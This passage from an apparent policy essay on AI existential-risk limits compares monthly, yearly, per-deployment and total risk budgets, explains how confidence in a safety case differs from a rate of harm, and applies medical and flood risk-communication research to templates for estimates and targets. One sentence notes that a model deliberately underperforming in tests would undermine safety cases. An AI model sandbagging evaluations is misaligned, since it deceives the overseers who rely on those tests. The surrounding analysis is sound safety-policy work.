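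### What a monthly ceiling can guarantee

Gan tested how this type of cap would work with a deadline. His main scenario caps the hazard at 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The deadline allows every stage of AI development to arrive up to 12 months late, so the transition can last up to 30 months.

A company that obeyed both rules could still be very dangerous. If the industry stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77.2%, slightly more than the 75% in the scenario with no rules. The rules would prevent the spike in risk at the end of the full-speed scenario but would allow about as much total risk in smaller monthly amounts.

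In practice, the result could be much better. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. To comply, the companies would have to learn enough to halve that danger nearly six times, and what they learned would protect people from the earlier models too. Under one policy that Gan simulated, the industry reaches the ceiling only at the end, and the total risk is 8%.

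Under that policy, companies devote all their computing power to safety research for a year, then repeat the original 18 months of development. Because they have much more computing power by then, they need only an eighth of it for development and can use the rest for safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months, which reduces the value of five years' services by 13%.

Whether any policy can succeed depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. At the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example, each halving of the danger takes at least 2.9 months, so the necessary research takes at least 17 of the 30 months. If productivity is less than 57% of that value, no policy can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline. The policy with the year of safety research does both if productivity is at least 69% of that value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results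 don't show whether any policy can.

A regulator who kept the ceiling and gave up the deadline might have to wait a long time. In Gan's simulation, the ceiling delays development by 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If a rule instead fixes how companies divide their computing power, development reaches each stage on a predictable date, but the risk depends on how well safety research goes.

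A monthly ceiling can raise the total risk. For example, a risk of 5% a month for four months comes to 18.5%, while 2% a month for a year comes to 21.5%. A company that moved from the first path to the second would meet a 2% ceiling but increase its total risk. When Gan tried ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the effect of the ceiling ranged from lowering the total risk by 74 percentage points to raising it by 24.

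Gan's percentages depend on a scenario that begins with a 75% risk, but a monthly limit is a weak guarantee in any scenario because the total risk it permits grows each month. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would restrict the total directly. Companies would still need enough time and productive enough research to stay within that limit.

### Months, years, deployments and a total budget

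A limit on cumulative hazard works like a budget. Suppose a government will accept a 10% risk over the whole transition, shared among three companies. If the transition takes 18 months, each company can average about 0.2% a month. If it takes 30 months, the average falls to about 0.12%. Slowing down no longer increases the permitted total, and if a fourth company enters, the others must take less risk.

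| Unit | What it can miss | Who could check it | How a company could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | A total that grows over many months | Assessors working inside the company | Stretch a dangerous project over several months |
| Year | A short period of extreme danger | A regulator reviewing yearly reports | Take most of the year's risk within a few weeks |
| Deployment | Danger from training and internal use | An auditor before each release | Divide one large release into many small ones |
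| Whole transition | When the danger comes, and what happens afterward | A body that keeps records for all companies | Record low estimates early, or declare the transition over |

A month is short enough for assessors to catch a sudden rise in danger if they look ahead, but developers can easily split a project across months. If training a much stronger model carries a 3% risk because of what the model might turn out to be, spreading the training over three months would satisfy a 1% monthly cap without making the model any safer.

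A year suits a deployed system that changes little, such as the one in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, but it is a poor fit for a rapid transition. A yearly limit of 11% allows about the same total risk as a monthly limit of 1%, but a company could take all of that risk in one week. Yearly checks could also come too late. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard is still below the ceiling when a regulator checks it after twelve months. It passes the ceiling about a month later, and the transition ends six months before the next review.

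An advantage of a limit per deployment is that a release is a clear decision, which a regulator can delay. But the total risk would depend on the number of releases. At a 0.1% risk each, fifty releases in a year would carry a combined risk of about 5%. The same limit would also apply to a release to a thousand users and a release to a billion. And it wouldn't cover a model that a company uses internally to do AI research and never releases, which might pose the greatest danger of loss of control.

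The choice of baseline creates another loophole. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that a system causes. They note that it is unclear whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier systems or those of its competitors. If it includes both, a company can release a series of systems, each slightly more dangerous than the last, while staying within the limit. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

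A total budget closes most of these gaps but is the hardest to administer. Somebody has to decide when the transition begins and ends. Gan's model stops when AI outperforms top experts, and a budget that stopped there would ignore anything those systems did later. Companies might also argue that they had used none of their budget because no catastrophe had occurred. But a person who survives a round of Russian roulette has still taken the risk, so the body in charge would have to record each estimate in advance and count it against the budget whatever happened.

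Companies could also divide risk by type or by legal structure. US rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. As Koessler and colleagues explain, regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the earlier total of 90 in a million. If AI-enabled hacking, biological weapons and loss of control had separate limits and no combined limit, each newly recognized danger would increase the total risk allowed. Under a cap per company, a firm could double the risk it was allowed to take by splitting in two.

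No single unit solves all of these problems. For the transition to very powerful AI, the best option is probably a total risk budget for the industry, which a regulator would convert into a monthly limit for each company. The regulator would recalculate these limits whenever the expected length of the transition or the number of companies changed. A major training run or release could trigger an additional check, but it would not entitle the company to any additional risk.

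The regulator would also have to stop companies from treating the limit as a level of risk they were entitled to reach. British nuclear operators must keep reducing risk, even when it is already below the limit, until further improvements would cost far more than they are worth. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts supported a similar duty for AI companies (0.90).

Any of these limits would need to bind all the leading companies. In Gan's model of racing companies, when one company slows to the pace best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other large technology companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan expects the accord not to change the speed of the race,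 although the audits could lower the risk by encouraging safety work.

### A rate of harm and confidence in a safety case

When a company says it is "99% sure" that a system meets its target, the 99% is its confidence in that claim, not a rate of harm. The claim may itself contain a much smaller probability.

Suppose a safety case concludes that a system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and an assessor is 99% confident in this conclusion. The assessor thinks the true risk could be 1% a year if the conclusion is wrong. The overall risk for the first year is about 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. That is a thousand times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the conclusion is wrong.

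To bring the overall risk down to one in ten million, the assessor would have to be at least 99.999% confident in the safety argument. Few arguments about a new technology deserve that much confidence. According to Stelling and colleagues, AI safety cases typically argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A model that deliberately performed badly in tests could completely undermine the first argument, however low the calculated risk.

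Doubt about an argument also accumulates differently from a yearly risk, because if the argument contains a mistake, it is the same mistake every year. In the example, the risk over ten years is about 1% of 9.6%, or roughly 0.1%. Someone who misread the assessor's 1% doubt as a 1% yearly risk would get 9.6%, which is about a hundred times too high.

The chance that at least one safety argument is wrong grows with the number of separate arguments. If a company produced ten unrelated safety cases, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was wrong would be almost 10%. Doubt can also grow as a system changes, because an argument about last year's model may no longer apply.

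Experience can't remove much of this doubt. An assessor would need about 300 company-months without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from that record alone, that the risk was below 1% per company-month. That is 25 years for one company, or more than eight years for three, and the companies would replace their models many times in that period. For a limit of one in ten million a year, the assessor would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Estimates of these risks will therefore rest mainly on arguments, and the number assessors compare with the target should include the chance that those arguments are wrong.

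Averaging the assessors' estimates can hide disagreement about those arguments. Suppose two assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1% and a third puts it at 2.5%. With equal weights, the average is 0.9%, so the company meets a 1% cap. If the third assessor is right, the company has a 37% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 18 months.

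## How to state an estimate or target so that it is read correctly

A safety target or estimate can use a sensible unit of time and still mislead the people who rely on it. A reader has understood a stated risk if they know roughly how large it is and can compare it with a risk stated over another period. They should also make the same decision when someone restates the risk over another period. For example, a minister who would fund a safety program after reading "1% a year for ten years" should also fund it after reading "9.6% within ten years".

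A wording works if it helps people understand the risk accurately, whether it leaves them more or less worried. It has succeeded if it reassures people who had overestimated the danger, and failed if it alarms people and leaves them believing that the danger is greater than the stated figure.

Many experiments measure concern or behavior instead of understanding. *Time-to-event versus ten-year-absolute-risk in cardiovascular risk prevention* (Adarkwah, Jegan and colleagues, 2016) reports a German trial that compared two ways of showing patients their risk of heart disease, one of which gave the risk over ten years. According to *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention*, the trial had 294 patients, and its main outcome was whether they kept to the behavior changes they had agreed with their doctor. That outcome can't show which patients understood their risk better.

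### The "100-year flood"

Engineers often call a flood with a 1% yearly chance a "100-year flood". The phrase describes a long-run average, but it sounds as if these floods come exactly 100 years apart. At a constant 1% a year, a century has a 37% chance of no such flood, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more.

*Expressing flood likelihood* describes two experiments on this wording. Participants read either a return period, such as "100-year flood", or a probability, then rated how likely a flood was and how concerned they felt. The researchers also varied how recently a flood had happened. In both experiments, the return period led people to treat a flood as less likely soon after the last one and more likely after a long gap.

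A yearly percentage only partly solves the problem. *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, an American Meteorological Society article about the same research, reports that recent experience still influenced people's expectations after they had read the numbers. A yearly percentage also leaves a homeowner to work out the total probability over a 30-year mortgage. Stating such totals improved both judgments and choices in research by De La Maza and colleagues.

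For a harm that can recur, a single probability for the whole period leaves out how many times it might happen. Chaudhry and colleagues list the probability of each outcome for a 1% yearly flood risk over 50 years: 60% for no flood, 31% for one, 8% for two and 1% for three or more. A similar list could describe the risk of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks. Extinction can happen only once, so an estimate of its risk needs only one probability for each period.

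Return periods can mislead when they are used for very low limits in AI safety. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case sets a limit of one in ten million a year. Restating this as "once in ten million years" would suggest that conditions stay the same for millions of years, although the safety case itself might need replacing within a year.

Adding a long time interval to a probability might also make it sound too reassuring. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people respond to different ways of stating health risks. In one study, adding "1 case per 3,500 years" to a probability made the threat seem smaller, while a shorter interval had no effect. Ancker and colleagues consider one such finding too little to support a conclusion.

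### Ten years or a lifetime

Doctors face a similar choice when they tell patients about heart disease. In *Influence of Cardiovascular Risk Communication Tools and Presentation Formats on Patient Perceptions*, Navar, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave 2,708 patients at 140 US medical practices three statements about the same hypothetical person's risk. The patients rated each risk and how willing they would be to take medication to lower it.

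| Statement | Called the risk high or very high | Very willing to take medication |
|---|---|---|
| 4% chance of death from cardiovascular disease within ten years | 25.7% | 63.1% |
| 15% chance of a cardiovascular event within ten years | 31.4% | 68.1% |
| 50% chance of a cardiovascular event within a lifetime | 70.1% | 77.9% |

Giving people the lifetime risk of an event instead of the ten-year risk changed how they perceived the risk much more than it changed their willingness to take medication. The share who called the risk high rose by 39 percentage points, while the share who were very willing to take medication rose by only 10.

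The difference doesn't prove that anyone misread the figures, because a patient who is told that the lifetime risk is 50% learns something about the risk after the first ten years. A patient who knew only that the ten-year risk was 15% could not work out the lifetime risk without knowing how long they would live and how the risk would change with age. At a constant 15% per decade, the total risk would take about 43 years to reach 50%.

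"Lifetime" is a vague period, since a 40-year-old can expect to live many more years than an 80-year-old. A question about whether AI will "ever" cause extinction is even vaguer. An estimate with an end date is easier to compare with others.

### "1 in X" and common denominators

Someone comparing "1 in 10" with "1 in 50" has to remember that the larger second number means a smaller risk. In 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues compared, a "1 in X" format made a risk seem more likely or more worrying than an equivalent percentage or a format like "10 in 100". They rate this evidence as strong. In *Current best practice for using presenting numbers probabilities in patient decision aids*, Bonner, Trevena and colleagues describe the effect as small but consistent and advise against using "1 in X" at all.

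Their alternative is to give every risk the same denominator, such as 10 in 100 and 2 in 100. AI risks also need to be stated over the same period. The AI Futures Project's monthly cap of 1% is about 14,000 in a billion per hour, which a reader can compare directly with aviation's 1 in a billion.

Ancker and colleagues found one study in which adding significant digits made a risk seem more likely. There is little reason to write "41.9%" when the estimate is a guess, and "about 42%" is easier to remember.

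### Graphs of risk over time

A graph can show the chance that a catastrophe will have happened by each year, but the number of years it covers may influence how people read it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes research in which web users saw survival graphs for a hypothetical disease and its treatment. When the graphs covered more years, people thought the treatment made a bigger difference, even though it reduced the risk by the same amount.

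One study in the systematic review *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* compared survival curves, which show how many people are still alive, with mortality curves, which show how many have died, using either 5 or 15 years of data. According to Trevena and colleagues, mortality curves may produce more consistent judgments across different periods, but patients understand them less well. A graph of the rising chance of an AI catastrophe resembles a mortality curve, so it may have the same advantage and weakness.

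For most readers, a table of two or three figures is safer than a graph with a logarithmic scale. On a logarithmic scale each step multiplies the risk by ten, so even the smallest AI estimates stay visible in a range that runs from one in a million to more than one in ten. However, *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids* (Trevena, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) cites a randomized trial in which people who saw Covid-19 deaths on a logarithmic scale understood them less accurately and made worse predictions than people who saw them on an ordinary scale.

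A picture of a single probability can also change how large it seems. Navar and colleagues randomly assigned patients to see numbers alone, a bar graph or a group of faces, and those who saw the faces were the least worried and least willing to take medication. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a risk looks larger when a picture shows only the people affected. A picture of 100 possible futures with ten colored in would show both the futures with a catastrophe and those without one, but nobody has established that it would help people understand an AI estimate.

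### Guidelines for patient decision aids

An international group of researchers has developed standards for patient decision aids, which are leaflets or programs that help people choose between medical options. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists the standards on probability. Under these standards, developers should state which population and period a figure covers, describe how uncertain it is, and keep the denominator, period and scale the same when comparing outcomes.

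The standards address real ambiguities. A patient who hears "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" may take it as a lifetime risk, when it is the one-year risk for people with pre-diabetes. Trevena and colleagues' 2013 review also gives the example of patients who hear that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. Some think this means problems in 30% of their own sexual encounters, when the doctor means 30% of the people who take the drug. Similarly, a reader of "1% per company per month" could take the 1% as the risk from the whole industry, or think that one company in a hundred will cause a catastrophe.

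The advice on time periods rests mainly on expert judgment. In 2013, Trevena and colleagues reported that no trials had compared formats for showing patients how risk develops over time. In the group's 2021 update, Bonner and colleagues still described knowledge about this subject as evolving. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) explain in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that this update was a narrative review of selected topics. Ancker and colleagues collected roughly 465 findings from research up to 2020, and only two compared shorter and longer periods. One came from Navar and colleagues, and Ancker and colleagues caution that patients may simply have responded to the larger number.

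A reader can't know what a probability means without a stated period, so the case for stating one doesn't depend on a trial. Evidence matters more for choosing the period and deciding whether to give more than one.

Developers of patient decision aids have guidelines but do not always follow them. In *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension*, two of the five aids received the lowest possible score for letting patients compare outcomes over the same period. AI companies and forecasters have no equivalent standard. Ziosi and colleagues left communication out of their survey of problems in AI risk management to keep its scope manageable.

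### Which horizon to choose

One approach is to give a figure for the period in which the decision has its effect, so that nobody has to convert it. A 30-year figure suits someone buying a house with a 30-year mortgage, and a two-year figure might suit a government considering a two-year limit on training. De La Maza and colleagues' results support this approach, since the totals that helped people covered periods relevant to them.

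Matching an estimate's time frame to the decision works less well when a short decision has long consequences. Training a model might take three months and affect the risk for decades, so an estimate covering only those three months would miss most of the effect. Readers of the same estimate also have different decisions to make. A voter may be thinking about the next election, and a parent about a child's lifetime.

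Researchers also disagree about whether shorter or longer periods are better in general. *Risky business*, a review of how doctors explain the results of predictive models to patients, concludes that periods under ten years "may lead to more accurate risk perceptions" and make people more inclined to change their behavior. Navar and colleagues found that the lifetime figure made people more willing to accept treatment. These findings conflict on motivation, so neither period is a safe default. They are compatible on accuracy, because Navar and colleagues measured how high the risk seemed, not whether people judged it correctly.

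Giving an estimate for both a short and a long period suits more readers and shows whether the danger is rising. Adding a nearer period helped people understand one aftershock forecast but not another, so giving both may only partly correct the belief that an event will come late.

A full curve gives the most information, but someone still has to choose the horizon at which it ends. It also requires the forecaster to have a view about every year, and few people who call their estimates guesses could defend the difference between their figures for 2034 and 2035.

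For most AI estimates, the best compromise is a main figure whose time frame matches the decision and a second figure for a nearer date. Specialists can have the curve as well. Estimates that appear side by side should have the same time frame. For example, if one forecaster gives figures for five and ten years and another only for five, a reader should compare the five-year figures.

Anyone tracking estimates over time should say whether the end date is fixed or moves forward. Suppose the yearly risk stays at about 1.05%. A forecaster who is asked every year about "the next ten years" will always answer 10%. One who is asked about the period ending in September 2036 will answer 10% in September 2026 but about 5% in September 2031, because only five years remain. A newspaper could report that drop as good news, although the yearly risk had not changed.

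### Objections to giving a figure

Some people may object that any choice of horizon is persuasion, since a longer one usually produces a larger number. Chicago Booth's *How Can Discount Brands Stay Discounted?* gives an example in its discussion of the flood experiments. A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to only 1% over a decade, which might be too little to change behavior, so it suggests that insurers consider citing an 18% risk over 200 years instead. The arithmetic is right, but no homeowner is planning for 200 years, and the only reason to choose that period is its effect on sales.

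No wording is completely neutral, but a writer can limit the bias by choosing the time horizon before seeing the number and by using the same horizon for harms and benefits. According to Trevena and colleagues' 2021 review, many US guidelines on cancer screening and prevention gave the benefits as relative changes, which look large, and the harms as absolute changes, which look small. An AI company would create a similar imbalance if it described the economic benefits of AI over thirty years and the risk of catastrophe over one month.

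Most readers can probably handle figures for two periods without being confused, but a list of six would be harder to justify. Bonner and colleagues report that giving the same risk as both a frequency and a percentage has no advantage, and that combining words with numbers may make people overestimate it. Those are different formats for the same fact, whereas a figure for a second period adds information about timing unless the risk is constant. Chaudhry and colleagues tested showing both figures, but their test doesn't show whether this confuses people, because it measured insurance purchases and not whether people understood the figures.

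The most serious objection is that estimates of AI risk are too uncertain to give at all. Hinton called one of his figures a "wild guess", and a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Bonner and colleagues also ask whether patients always need numbers, since many people struggle to judge whether a figure is high or low. They suggest that a category such as "high risk" might sometimes be clearer, but say this still needs evidence.

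Words for probability can also be misread. European guidance on medicines calls a side effect "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people. Ancker and colleagues summarize 12 findings on such official terms, in which people who read the words thought side effects were more likely, or more worrying, than people who read the matching numbers did. Trevena and colleagues' 2013 review found that patients whose decision aids included numbers were about 1.7 times as likely to perceive their risk accurately as patients who received no numbers.

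Those medical figures came mostly from counting what happened to large numbers of patients. Understanding an AI estimate perfectly won't help a reader if the estimate is wrong. Still, a politician who hears only that the danger is "serious" has to guess the probability and the period, and may guess ones the speaker didn't intend. A rough number with a range and a named source is better, if the speaker has a number in mind. A researcher who can't say whether the risk is 0.1% or 50% should say so.

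Giving a range may make a risk seem more likely or more worrying. Showing uncertainty had this effect in five of the 12 comparisons that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, and made no difference in the others. In one further study, a wide range raised the perceived risk but a narrow one did not. People who read "5–25%" may therefore worry more than people who read "12%". The purpose of the range is to show how uncertain the estimate is, even if it does not help readers judge the size of the risk.

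### A template for an estimate

In the tables below, "tested" means that researchers have compared statements with and without the element in at least one field. "Borrowed" means that guidelines or rules in another field require the element, but researchers have not directly tested whether it helps readers. "Untested" means that neither applies. Researchers have not tested any of the elements in this way with AI risks.

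| Element | What to state | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction, loss of control, or a stated level of harm | Borrowed from decision aids |
| Period | The start date, length and end date | Borrowed from decision aids |
| Timing | A figure for a nearer date, or when most of the danger is likely to fall | Tested for aftershocks, with mixed results |
| Condition | Anything the estimate assumes, and how likely that is | Untested |
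| Range | The lowest and highest plausible figures, and what the range covers | Tested in medicine, with mixed results |
| Judgment | Who made the estimate, when and on what basis | Untested |

The last element, whose estimate it is, matters more for AI than for most medical risks. Bonner and colleagues observe that probability fits populations better than individual patients, who "only experience outcomes, not probabilities". Humanity is in the patient's position because it has only one future. A probability of extinction therefore expresses someone's confidence, and readers need to know whose.

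Hubinger's "above 10% within a decade" could become:

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036 at more than 10%. He thought the risk from the models of the time was low, but worried about future superintelligence. The estimate was his personal judgment, and he gave no upper limit and no figure for an earlier date.

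The rewrite leaves gaps because filling them would mean inventing his views. "More than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. He stated no condition, so the figure should already account for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by 2036. An interviewer could ask him for an upper limit and a three-year figure.

A headline can't fit every detail, but "AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036, says Anthropic researcher" includes the event, the end date and the source. Including these would have prevented the errors in several reports on his estimate.

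A forecaster can fill in the whole template from the start. With invented numbers, the result might be:

> In January 2027, I put the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036 at 12%, including 1% by the end of 2029. These figures allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. They are my own judgment, and a year of new evidence could reasonably move the ten-year figure to anywhere between 5% and 25%.

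A reader can use this to work out an average yearly risk of about 0.3% for the first three years and 1.7% for the next seven. The last sentence also explains what "5–25%" means, since a reader might otherwise think the range described disagreement among several experts.

### A template for a safety target

A target needs different information because it describes how much risk a company may take, not how much somebody expects.

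| Element | What to state | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What the limit is per, and whether it counts harm that occurs later | Borrowed from aviation and nuclear power |
| Number | How many companies or systems it covers | Untested |
| Total permitted | The highest combined risk over the whole period | Tested for floods |
| Review date | When the regulator will recalculate the limit, and what would trigger an earlier review | Untested |

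"Under 1% per company per month" gives only the unit. Using the three companies and 18 months in the AI Futures Project's example, a fuller version would be:

> For the next 18 months, each of the three leading companies may create an average risk of existential catastrophe of at most 1% a month, including harm that occurs later. If all three reach this limit, their combined risk over the 18 months could be about 42%. The regulator will review the limit after six months, or sooner if another company joins or the transition is likely to last longer than 18 months.

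The six-month review is just an example. The total is 42% only if the companies' risks are independent. If all the danger came from a shared flaw, it would be about 17%. A regulator could state both figures by writing "between 17% and 42%, depending on how far the companies' risks overlap".

A legislator might accept a limit stated as "under 1%" and reject the same limit stated as "up to 42%". The larger figure would raise concern, but it would also correct a misunderstanding about the total risk allowed. However, someone could misread it and report that regulators expect a 42% chance of catastrophe, when the companies might stay far below the limit. The words "permitted" or "if all three take the full amount" should therefore always appear next to the number.

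Researchers could test the rewritten target by randomly giving people either the short or the full version, then asking how much total risk the three companies could create in 18 months, whether a limit of 10% per company per year would be stricter or looser, and whether they would vote for the target. The 10% limit would be slightly stricter, because 1% a month comes to 11.4% a year. A week later, the same people could see the other version and vote again. If the full version works, more of its readers should answer the first two questions correctly, and fewer should change their vote after seeing the other version.
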